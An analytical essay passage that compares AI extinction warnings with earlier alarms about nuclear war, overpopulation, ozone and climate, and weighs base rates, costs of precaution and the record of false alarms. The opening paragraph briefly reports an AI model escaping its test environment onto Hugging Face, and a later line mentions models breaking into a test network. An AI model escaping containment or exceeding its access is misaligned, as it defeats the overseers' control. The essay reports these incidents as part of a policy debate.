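Some critics think the language of AI warnings plays down the companies' responsibility. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, discusses an OpenAI model that got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Journalists wrote that the model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI's engineers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She was right to blame the engineers, but this does not weaken the warning, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect engineers to make mistakes with much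 more capable systems too.

Palladium claims that every prediction of technological doom since the 1930s has included calls for world government. This fits the two nuclear texts well. Russell accepted that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". Schell wanted to begin with a freeze on new nuclear weapons, but thought that countries would eventually have to give up their ordinary armies too, because a country losing a conventional war would rebuild its bombs. The claim does not fit the other texts. Ehrlich's main proposals were for national governments, and Hansen proposed no policy in his testimony. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to stop one kind of work, which would restrict governments far less than abolishing their armies.

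### Probabilities and promises of abundance

In the AI debate, people give the chance of extinction as a number, and they say that AI could also make everyone rich and healthy. Both features have precedents, though they look new.

None of the founding AI texts contains a probability of extinction. Individuals such as Hinton and Hubinger have given one, and individuals have also put figures on other dangers. In 2003 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century, mainly because of what people might do with new technology. Hansen's 99%, by contrast, was his confidence that the warming was a real trend, not the chance of a catastrophe.

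A striking precedent comes from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might start a reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of this had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, said that their calculations had ruled the danger out completely, so Compton's limit may never have affected the decision.

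Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Compton's number is also better grounded, because the physicists could calculate how quickly a fireball would lose its energy, and nobody can do a similar calculation for a superintelligence. Unlike in the earlier debates, people building the technology publicly give it a substantial chance of killing everyone and continue to build it.

Schell argued without a probability because he regarded extinction as an infinite loss, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". On that view, a 0.1% chance of extinction is as unacceptable as a 10% chance. But the same argument applies to any action with some chance, however small, of leading to extinction. If banning superintelligence left humanity slightly less able to stop an engineered plague, the expected loss from a ban would be infinite too, and both the ban and the technology would be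 unacceptable. People who give even rough probabilities can compare the two dangers, but they give up Schell's claim that the size of the risk makes no moral difference.

The promise of a good future is older than the AI companies. In *Secular Apocalyptic Themes in the Nuclear Era*, Wojcik (1997) found that many nineteenth-century writers who imagined the destruction of the world also imagined a better society afterwards, while most warnings since 1945 have been bleaker. Russell's "new Paradise" is an exception, but he expected it to come from peace, whereas AI executives expect abundance to come from the dangerous technology itself. According to Ball, Hassabis has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Amodei suggested in a 2024 essay that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

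President Eisenhower had made a similar offer in December 1953. He described to the United Nations how destructive nuclear weapons had become and proposed using atomic energy for farming, medicine and electricity, so that man's inventiveness would be "consecrated to his life". But a government can build reactors without building bombs, though having reactors makes bombs easier to build. With superintelligence, the same system might cure diseases or kill everyone, depending on whether its makers had aligned it. People who want the cures therefore have a reason to risk building it, and nobody had that reason to build hydrogen bombs.

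In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds "theological overtones" in the story that AI will bring either total destruction or salvation. This fairly describes how some executives talk, and the promise of salvation comes mostly from people who sell AI. But the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning, which Lennard quotes as an example, contains no promise of salvation, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer abundance as a reason to build the technology.

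### Warnings as secular apocalypse

Scholars noticed the religious form of modern warnings long before the argument about AI. In "Divided Apocalypse" (1983), the political scientist Michael Barkun compared Christian predictions of the end of the world with predictions by academics and other secular writers. He observed that the secular writers mostly addressed officials, business leaders and journalists who might be able to prevent the catastrophe. Pielke's *The New Apocalypticism* reprints long passages of Barkun's essay.

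Barkun thought religious and secular writers differed mainly in how they understood events. Religious writers see a flood or a war as a sign of an end that God has already fixed, while secular writers see it as one of the causes of an end that people may still avert by acting differently. The secular view is more hopeful, but it raises the question of who would be to blame for the disaster. Barkun found that some writers blamed a small, powerful group, as Coxon does, and others blamed the victims for behaving unwisely, as Ehrlich did.

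Jimmie Killingsworth and Jacqueline Palmer traced the same kind of storytelling in environmental writing in "Millennial Ecology" (1996). Carson began *Silent Spring* with a fable about a town where no birds sang, and told her readers that no such town existed. Killingsworth and Palmer argued that writers use such stories to challenge the belief that controlling nature is always progress, and that readers who take them as literal forecasts miss the point. This explains Carson's fable well but is a poor defence of Ehrlich, who specified how many people would die and in which decade. The historian Frederick Buell described the environmental writing of that period as "apocalyptically final", and argued that any history of it must account for both the predicted disasters that didn't happen and the growing alarm since.

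Spencer Weart, a physicist turned historian, found in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) that the plots of nuclear stories were older than nuclear physics, as Crease explains in *Nuclear fear revisited*. In these stories, an arrogant scientist uses special machines to discover nature's secrets and releases a power he cannot control. In earlier versions he was a magician or an alchemist. On the day of the Hiroshima bombing, a radio broadcaster compared the bomb to Frankenstein, according to Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*. AI warnings fit this plot at least as well, because AI researchers really are trying to make something that thinks.

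These studies help explain why some warnings spread so easily. People already know the story and may believe a new version before hearing any evidence. A warning's popularity is therefore a weak reason to accept it. But Weart's critics saw that this doesn't settle whether the warning is true. In *Images that shape the nuclear debate*, a Christian Science Monitor reviewer asked whether opponents of nuclear power who used primitive images might still be "pointing to real problems", and replied that only an analysis of the facts could settle it.

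A shared form would count against a warning only if false warnings had that form more often than true ones. An example from Wojcik suggests that the form reveals little. A San Francisco group called the Society for Secular Armageddonism ran a telephone "Hotline of Doom", which played callers a list of the causes of the coming end of the world, followed by a tolling bell. The list included the population explosion, which did not bring the famines Ehrlich predicted, but also ozone depletion, acid rain and the greenhouse effect, all of which scientists had measured. A caller who dismissed the whole list because of the bell would have been wrong about those three.

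Some of the scholars make the same distinction. Barkun allowed that the secular or the religious writers might be correct. Weart spent years showing that old imagery had distorted the debate about nuclear power, and then told Matthews (2012), in *Questions and answers with Spencer Weart*, that global warming was "our great long-term problem". He worried about exaggerated nuclear fear largely because it held back a low-carbon source of energy.

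Nearness, totality and certainty are part of what a warning claims as well as how it sounds, so they need separate treatment. Showing that everyone will die within a decade takes more evidence than showing that many people might die eventually. Ehrlich was wrong because he was certain about a date and a death toll that the evidence did not support, and he would have been equally wrong in the style of a government report.

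### Who gave the warnings?

The signatories of the 1955 manifesto oversimplified when they claimed that experts' views on the danger did not depend on "their politics or prejudices", only on how much they knew. Edward Teller, who knew as much about hydrogen bombs as anyone, argued in 1958 that worldwide fallout from nuclear tests was a minor danger, and he wanted the tests to continue.

Leo Szilard is the closest parallel to today's AI researchers. He conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first, he helped write the letter in which Einstein alerted President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible. By July 1945 he was collecting signatures against dropping the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. In 1950 he warned that a bomb containing cobalt could spread radiation that stayed lethal for years. Palladium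 points out that nobody ever built one, and that the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the whole Earth.

Many AI researchers give the same reason for continuing that Szilard gave, that a rival will otherwise get there first. Szilard's rival, Germany, was much further behind than he feared. Joseph Rotblat, who later signed the manifesto, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Almost all his colleagues stayed, although the original reason for the work had gone. AI companies have strong competitors, so their fear of losing is better founded. But the fact that Rotblat's colleagues stayed is a reason to doubt that the companies would stop if the competition disappeared.

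Ehrlich was not warning about something he had helped to build, and he was writing outside his speciality. Before 1968, other scientists knew him for research on butterflies and the plants they feed on, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. He understood how animal populations grow, but his forecast depended on farming, trade and human birth rates. His 1968 book made him famous. The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that it sold more than 2 million copies and that he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. Fame probably doesn't explain the prediction, because he made it before he was famous, but it may have made the prediction harder to withdraw.

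Critics have accused climate scientists of exaggerating to win research grants. The best answer is that scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reached the same conclusions even though their employer had the opposite interest. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined the temperature projections that the company's scientists had reported in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003. They found that 63% to 83% of the projections were consistent with later warming, depending on the test. The projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade. Their average skill score was 0.72, compared with 0.38 to 0.66 for Hansen's three scenarios.

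Exxon's scientists had also rejected the idea of a coming ice age, and had correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000. Yet in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told the public that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models". Exxon's findings were not fully independent of the universities' findings, because the company's scientists collaborated with academics and published some of their work. Still, Exxon would have benefited greatly from finding a mistake, and its researchers did not find one.

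The AI warnings have not passed a comparable test. Exxon's scientists wrote down temperature predictions that anyone could later check against measurements. Coxon and Hubinger say that their colleagues are privately as worried as they are. This suggests that the fear that AI might kill everyone is sincere, but outsiders have no similar way to check whether it is accurate.

### Is the AI warning a sales pitch?

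Exxon played down the danger of its product, as tobacco companies had done. AI companies have often emphasized the danger of theirs, and several critics think they profit from doing so. Serazio argues that investors who have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI need to believe it is the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end humanity. He accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising" and can help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it.

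Others say the warnings benefit the companies in different ways. Andrew Ng, who once led AI research at Google and Baidu, argued in 2023 that large firms were spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would hinder competitors who give their models away. Altman had asked the Senate that May for a licensing system for powerful models. Lennard thinks talk of extinction distracts from existing harms. She finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown in September 2026, when Americans were organising against data centres and some schools were banning AI.

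A simpler explanation for their timing is that Coxon had resigned less than a week before Lennard wrote. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are also evidence against the idea that extinction warnings make people forget present harms, though they tested ordinary readers, not legislators, who have less time.

The sales-pitch theory also does not easily explain where the warning came from. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, had nothing to sell when he said in 1951 that people should expect machines eventually to take control. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI's founders did not invent this fear to sell a product, though they later used it to attract staff and donations, so it has helped to build at least one company.

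Several of the people giving the warning have no product to sell, or made sacrifices to speak. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let him keep them. Yudkowsky and Soares gain readers and donors from their warning, but the halt they want would end the leading companies' main business, so the warning is unlikely to be a sales pitch for AI.

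These examples answer the charge of cynicism, but they do not fully answer Serazio, because a sincere warning could still help the industry. To test his argument, someone would have to find out whether the warnings bring in customers or investment, and there is little evidence that they do. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings, though a few days of share prices are weak evidence. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping people to start businesses. The examples he describes show AI organising a book club and writing a child's fan letter. When the companies pay for advertising, they seem to prefer to present AI as convenient.

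Ball's objection is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. He believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of it. The Exxon case shows this is not always true, since the company's scientists judged the danger of its product very well. But those scientists were making projections about the subject they studied, whereas Coxon, as Marcus argued, is a weaker witness on some of the subjects his warning covers.

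Ball also complains that interviewers have not asked Hubinger how he arrived at his figure, which seems to Ball "plucked out of thin air". Ehrlich was sincere too, but if reporters had asked him how he knew that farmers could not grow enough food in time, they would have found the weakest part of his case.

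## What did acting on the warnings cost or prevent?

Ehrlich's forecast of famine could do little harm by itself, but the governments of India and China acted on the same fear, and millions of people suffered as a result. Governments also acted on a warning about the ozone layer, and very probably prevented a disaster.

### Sterilisation in India

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. In April 1976 her government announced a population policy that raised the payments for sterilisation, tied part of each state's funding to its results, and allowed states to make the operation compulsory. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, pushed the campaign hardest.

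Officials in India made sterilisation a condition of getting irrigation water, ration cards, rickshaw licences, medical care and promotions, according to Matthew Connelly's history *Fatal Misconception*, quoted in Bet On It's *India, 1977*. Even policemen and train conductors had sterilisation quotas.

Doctors in India sterilised 8.1 million people in the year to March 1977, about three-quarters of them men. The target was 4.3 million, and the total the year before was 2.6 million, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025). A later commission of inquiry received reports of 1,774 deaths and 548 complaints that doctors had sterilised unmarried people. The official totals do not separate people who agreed freely from people who had no real choice.

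Delhi carried out nearly five times its target number of sterilizations, while Kerala, in the far south, missed its own target. Sur (2021), in *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, found that distance from Delhi accounts for two-thirds of the variation between states, which suggests that Sanjay Gandhi's personal influence mattered a great deal. Sur also found that forty years later, households in the worst-affected states trusted government doctors less and were less likely to use free public clinics. Average exposure reduced the use of public care by an estimated 19 percentage points, in a sample where 44% used it. Northern states differ from southern ones in many ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but people had good reason for distrust, since some health workers had told men that the operation could be reversed.

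Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. In the states where sterilisations had risen most, her party lost 141 of 142 seats. Sterilisations fell below a million the next year.

### Did Ehrlich or foreign funders cause it?

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) claims that India and China adopted Ehrlich's ideas, with backing from the World Bank. The dates do not support this for India. A Congress party committee recommended limits on population growth in 1940, and in 1967, a year before Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, the minister Sripati Chandrasekhar wanted to make sterilisation compulsory for every man with more than three children, but the cabinet refused. In his book, Ehrlich praised a version of this plan, wrote that America should have sent helicopters and surgical instruments to help, and called it "coercion in a good cause".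 He can be seriously faulted for endorsing the idea, but it originated in India.

Foreign funders had more influence than Ehrlich. Prakash, in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, draws on Connelly's research to show that the Ford Foundation paid for training and equipment and placed consultants inside the health ministry. In 1966 India adopted cash payments for sterilisation, as Ford, the World Bank and others had been recommending. Famine struck Bihar that year, and 100,000 people there accepted sterilisation or a contraceptive device. The number doubled the next year. Prakash argues that hungry people who accept an operation for money are not choosing freely, and that the coercion therefore began well before 1975. In 1970 a Ford report suggested that the urgency of the problem might justify compulsory sterilisation.

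Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, said in 1969 that population pressure was "very much like the threat of nuclear war", as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. His staff acknowledged in a briefing note for a visit to India (World Bank, *Travel briefs, India 01*, 1976) that the pressures on people "approach coercion" and that some abuses must be occurring. They also wrote that India would have "blazed a new trail" if the public went along with the "bold strategy".

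Other historians put more weight on domestic politics. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014) uses the commission of inquiry's archive to argue that Indira Gandhi's government saw sterilisation as a technical fix for the poverty she had promised to end. The two explanations are compatible. Foreign alarm helped build a programme with targets and payments, and an Indian government with emergency powers decided to force people into it.

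### China's one-child policy

China used force on a larger scale. From 1980 the government limited most couples to one child, though after 1984 many rural couples whose first child was a girl could have a second. In 1983 alone, medical staff carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, according to Whyte, Wang and Cai in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015).

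Chinese officials have claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced this figure to a study that assumed that, without the policy, birth rates would have continued along a straight line fitted to those of 1950 to 1970. This projected 28 births per 1,000 people in China in 1998. The average that year was 22 in 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory programme. At least 70% of the fall in Chinese fertility came before the one-child policy began, as the average number of children per woman dropped from nearly six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. Officials used coercion during that earlier fall too, keeping records of women's menstrual cycles and harassing women with unauthorised pregnancies until they agreed to abortions.

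Greenhalgh (2003), an anthropologist, argues that the core ideas of China's one-child policy came from Western science, above all from the Club of Rome, which had commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she describes how Song Jian, a leading missile scientist, adapted the Club's methods and persuaded China's leaders that limiting nearly all couples to one child was the scientific solution. His group calculated that China, which then had about a billion people, should have 700 million or fewer by around 2080.

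Whyte and colleagues agree that these projections gave the policy a scientific appearance. But China's leaders had been considering a one-child rule since 1978, before they had Song's projections, because they wanted income per person to grow faster. The government was already punishing couples who had too many children. Western models probably helped make the policy stricter, but they do not explain why China was willing to use force.

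### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

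The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and starts again, so a single atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules.

British scientists reported in 1985 that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic loss. The treaty at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew, governments tightened it, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and every country eventually joined the treaty.

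Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modelled a world without the treaty in 2009, assuming production kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065, and the midday summer sun in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. The scenario is probably too gloomy, because people would have reacted as the damage got worse. But the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so a late ban would still have left generations with much more skin cancer.

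The treaty meets both tests for calling a harm averted. Scientists had measured the damage as it happened, and the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere began to fall after production stopped. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol was also cheap. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported in 2007 that American officials had expected the treaty to cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

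### What test bans achieved

The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground dealt well with fallout, one of the dangers in the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked that year at a little over 0.1 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the natural background, and had fallen to about 0.005 millisieverts by 2000. France and China did not sign the treaty and tested in the open air until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

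The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground. The treaty allowed underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. A 1996 treaty that would ban all nuclear tests has never come into force, but North Korea was the only country to test a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

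### What would restricting AI cost?

A pause would stop companies from training more powerful models for a fixed time. An open letter in March 2023 proposed a pause of six months. Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently. A licensing system would let developers continue only with a regulator's approval.

All three would need inspectors who could detect cheating. Only a few companies train the largest models, just as only a few made CFCs, and their data centres are hard to hide. But Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a developer could match a banned model with less than a hundredth of the computing power, so inspectors would have to watch far more places.

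Pessimists Archive argues that slowing AI would kill people whom new drugs could have saved. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. In the most favourable case for AI, superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived. About 0.7% of the people now alive would then die during a one-year delay, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. During a 14-year delay, about 10% would die, which matches Hubinger's whole estimate of the risk. So even on this assumption a short pause could easily be worthwhile, but a permanent ban would be very hard to justify to someone who counted only people alive today.

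The economist Charles Jones found in 2024 that people who weigh income against risk in the usual way should accept only a few per cent chance of extinction in return for very fast economic growth. If AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk rose to roughly 25 per cent, because people would also gain longer lives.

Supporters of restrictions reply that a delay only postpones the benefits, while extinction would end them permanently and prevent later generations from being born. They add that governments could ban superintelligence and still allow specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and already helps drug researchers.

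Critics also fear that restrictions would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who favours openly shared models, argued in 2023 that licensing would leave the most powerful systems to governments and a few large companies. An international ban would need even stronger enforcement. Pessimists Archive quotes Yudkowsky's proposals to "track all GPUs sold" (the chips used to train AI) and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. He accepted that this could mean some risk of nuclear war. His supporters answer that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, giving it to the winner or to the system itself.

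The comparison with forced sterilisation is weak in one respect, because AI restrictions would mainly affect wealthy companies, while sterilisation was forced on poor people. It is stronger as a warning about emergency powers. Indian officials had sterilisation quotas to meet, and no free press or opposition could object, whereas the countries that negotiated the ozone treaty could argue over its terms and refuse to sign.

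### When does a precaution pay?

The usual rule is that a precaution is worth taking if

probability of the harm × effectiveness of the precaution × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

Effectiveness is the share of the risk that the precaution removes. If the cost is 2, the loss is 100 and the precaution removes half the risk, the threshold is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 4%. The table applies this to estimates of the risk from AI, though the second estimate also includes a permanent loss of human control.

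| Source of the estimate | Probability | Expected loss prevented | Worth a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | 10% | 5 | Yes |
| AI researchers, lower survey median, 2023 | 5% | 2.5 | Yes |
| AI specialists in the forecasting tournament, 2022 | 3% | 1.5 | No |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.19 | No |

If 100 stands for the death of everyone alive, a cost of 2 equals 164 million deaths, far more than most proposals would cost. With a cost of 0.1 and the same effectiveness, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and even the superforecasters should favour acting. But a low-cost measure may also do little, and if it removed only 5% of the risk, the threshold would rise to 2%.

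By this rule, population control was a bad response to the famines Ehrlich predicted, however likely they were, because it could not have worked in time and so would have had almost no effect. But the rule doesn't account for who bears the harm. Forcing an operation on a poor man to benefit others would wrong him even if the total benefit outweighed the harm.

The rule is hard to apply to extinction because people disagree about the size of the loss. Someone who counts future generations might judge it a thousand times larger, which would cut the threshold from 4% to 0.004%. Almost any story about extinction would then justify almost any sacrifice, which is much the same problem as with Schell's infinite loss. Yudkowsky has criticised arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and says his own case does not depend on one because he thinks the probability is high.

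The rule also works best for repeated decisions. Axios observed that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor. But regulators can check those risks against past cases, and nobody can do that for extinction.

Since the probability is so uncertain, measures that governments can undo are easier to defend. If a one-year pause turns out to be unnecessary, people lose a year of benefits but may learn something about the danger. Losing control of a superintelligence might be irreversible, as most of the sterilisations in India were. The ozone treaty allowed for changes by requiring experts to review the evidence at least every four years, after which governments could adjust the limits.

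A pause is not fully reversible either, since a country that paused might fall behind one that did not. Temporary measures can also outlast their purpose. In 1980 China's Communist Party told its members that the one-child policy might be needed for about thirty years. Fertility was below replacement level by the early 1990s, but the government kept the policy until the end of 2015. A pause on AI would be less likely to outlast its purpose if it expired automatically unless legislators renewed it.

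## Do past false alarms count against AI warnings?

Whether the benefits of pausing AI outweigh the drawbacks depends on how likely the harm is, and many sceptics judge that likelihood by the record of past warnings. Since the First World War, distinguished and sincere people have warned that one technology after another would probably destroy civilisation, and civilisation has survived. The sceptics conclude that a new warning of the same kind deserves little belief.

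### A century of failed predictions

Ben Landau-Taylor gives the fullest version of this argument in Palladium. One of his early examples is Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, who told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that aircraft would do more than anything else to destroy it. Aircraft did burn cities in that war, but Landau-Taylor estimates that it killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. After 1945 people expected the end to come from nuclear explosions, and later from fallout, nuclear winter, famine, exhausted mines, pollution or heat. He thinks the public loses interest in a predicted catastrophe if it hasn't happened within 20 or 30 years, usually without anyone having refuted the prediction.

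Landau-Taylor also explains why careful authors rarely have to admit a mistake. They show that an extreme version of a danger would be fatal, which is usually true. Then they or their followers describe how it could happen within a decade or two, and call this a model or a scenario. Journalists and film-makers drop the qualifications, and when nothing happens the authors can reply that they never predicted it. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, is one of his AI examples. When critics took the title as a date for the apocalypse, its authors added a note saying that 2027 was only the single most likely year for AI to match human abilities. Their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor is right that readers should look hardest at the step from "possible" to "soon", but these authors did give dates that events can prove wrong.

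Mueller's essay of September 2026 lists past predictions that were stated as certainties. Around the end of the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was "close at hand and cannot be evaded", and the American diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". Mueller finds today's AI alarmists "more cagey". He argues that if everyone is still alive in ten years, people who put the chance of extinction at 10% could say they were "90 percent right".

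He is correct that ten more years of survival would barely count against a forecast of 10%, though they would also do little to vindicate people who say the risk is tiny. A large set of such forecasts would be easier to test. If thirty unrelated disasters each had a 10% chance of happening, there would be only about a 4% chance that none of them happened. But Wells, Grew and Morgenthau said that disaster was certain. Their failed predictions are good evidence against people who claim such certainty, but much weaker evidence against someone who says 10%, because that person also expects to survive.

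Mueller also endorses a *New York Times* editorial arguing that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If that is what happened with nuclear weapons, the warnings about them don't belong on a list of false alarms.

### Is Yudkowsky another Ehrlich?

A Pessimists Archive essay compares Ehrlich and Yudkowsky by mixing up their quotations. Ehrlich said in 1970, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", which sounds like an AI warning. Yudkowsky once gave children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". They will reach kindergarten age in 2027 and 2028. The essay calls both men fatalists who have staked too much of their reputations to question their own positions.

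Both were far more certain than most specialists, and both supported drastic remedies. Yudkowsky also made a dated prediction that failed. In about 1999, when he was 20 or so, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in 2022. His record on AI looks better. In late 2021 he gave at least a 16% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Superforecasters later thought this much less likely. One forecast is weak evidence of skill, though this one was about AI.

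Ehrlich's and Yudkowsky's arguments differ more than their quotations do. Ehrlich unconditionally predicted famine by a certain date and was wrong. Yudkowsky's warning applies only if someone builds a superintelligence, which nobody has done yet. Ehrlich's mistake about how fast farmers could raise output has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

The essay's most useful objection is to Yudkowsky's comparison of people fighting a superintelligence to a child playing against a chess program. Pessimists Archive argues that chess has narrow limits and that a program can play itself millions of times, so the game is a poor model of the world. It adds that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns. A reader replied under the essay that this explains why machines mastered chess first, but not why they would never master messier work. In the reader's view, the important question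 is whether returns diminish before or after AI becomes dangerous. The reader's answer was better, and AI's progress since 2023 has strengthened it, although nobody yet knows where the returns diminish.

### When does a repeated warning become a failed one?

Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asked how many years the world has to go without ending before people accept that the reason for expecting the end was wrong. Pessimists Archive asks Yudkowsky the same question and predicts he will never answer it.

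Anyone who gives a range of dates can calculate how much confidence to lose as time passes without the event. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, imagined someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. After 500 days without the event, that person should still be 98% sure. After 900 days they should be 91% sure, and after 990 about 50%. Most of the loss of confidence comes at the very end, so it was reasonable to take a dated warning seriously for most of its term, but unreasonable to defend Ehrlich's after the 1980s. Yudkowsky gives no range, so the passage of time alone cannot refute his warning, which makes it less useful to anyone who has to plan. It would be refuted if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and it left people alive.

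Alexander offers a different example, read out on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. An adviser warns a group of people that a drug may not be safe. They take 100 milligrams and are fine, and the adviser tells them not to go higher. They take 250 and then 500, with the same warning each time and no harm. They decide that the adviser is a fraud, take 1,000 milligrams and die. The adviser had said only that nobody knew whether the smaller doses would kill them, so surviving those doses did not prove the adviser wrong.

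The example suits AI because AI capability, like the dose, keeps rising. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. That was probably a false alarm, but it is poor evidence about the risk from the models that broke into AISI's hardest test network this year. The example suits nuclear weapons less well, since the world has far fewer of them than in the 1980s and has already lived with the larger number.

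One of Alexander's readers asked how many safe doses it would take before the adviser should admit that the drug is harmless. The answer depends on how dangerous the adviser thought it was at the start, and on whether there is anything to compare the drug with. Another commenter pointed out that nobody should have started to think Fidel Castro was immortal when he reached 90, but that they would have had to consider it if he had reached 150. People can judge this because they have records of how long humans live. There are no such records for AI, so believers and sceptics can both keep their opinions when a new model turns out to be harmless.

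### Examples on both sides

In an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answered critics who had compared fear of AI to an old fear of coffee. He objected that anyone can pick examples. Overpopulation did not kill hundreds of millions of people, but AIDS and the Second World War each killed tens of millions. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol until both had done great harm. A list of needless panics would be informative only if such panics were more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts anyone has shown that they are.

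How someone found the examples also matters. If someone collecting reasons to expect a Russian victory in Ukraine mentions that Russia has good tanks, the listener learns almost nothing, because every army is better at something. Alexander admits his own side does this too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust claims that something is impossible, but it is no more evidence for superintelligence than the coffee example is evidence against it.

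Alexander lists the Black Death among prophecies of mass death that came true, but it is hard to name anyone who prophesied it. Covid-19 is a better example. In September 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The pandemic began within months, and the WHO estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. Baldwin's warning could go on either side's list, because he was right about the bombing of cities and wrong about the end of European civilisation.

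The blogger algon33 thinks many of the warnings people now laugh at were right in this partial way. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee shops did foster revolution. But society survived, and algon33 accepts that the benefits outweighed the losses. The dispute about AI is over how large the harm would be, so being right about the mechanism is not enough.

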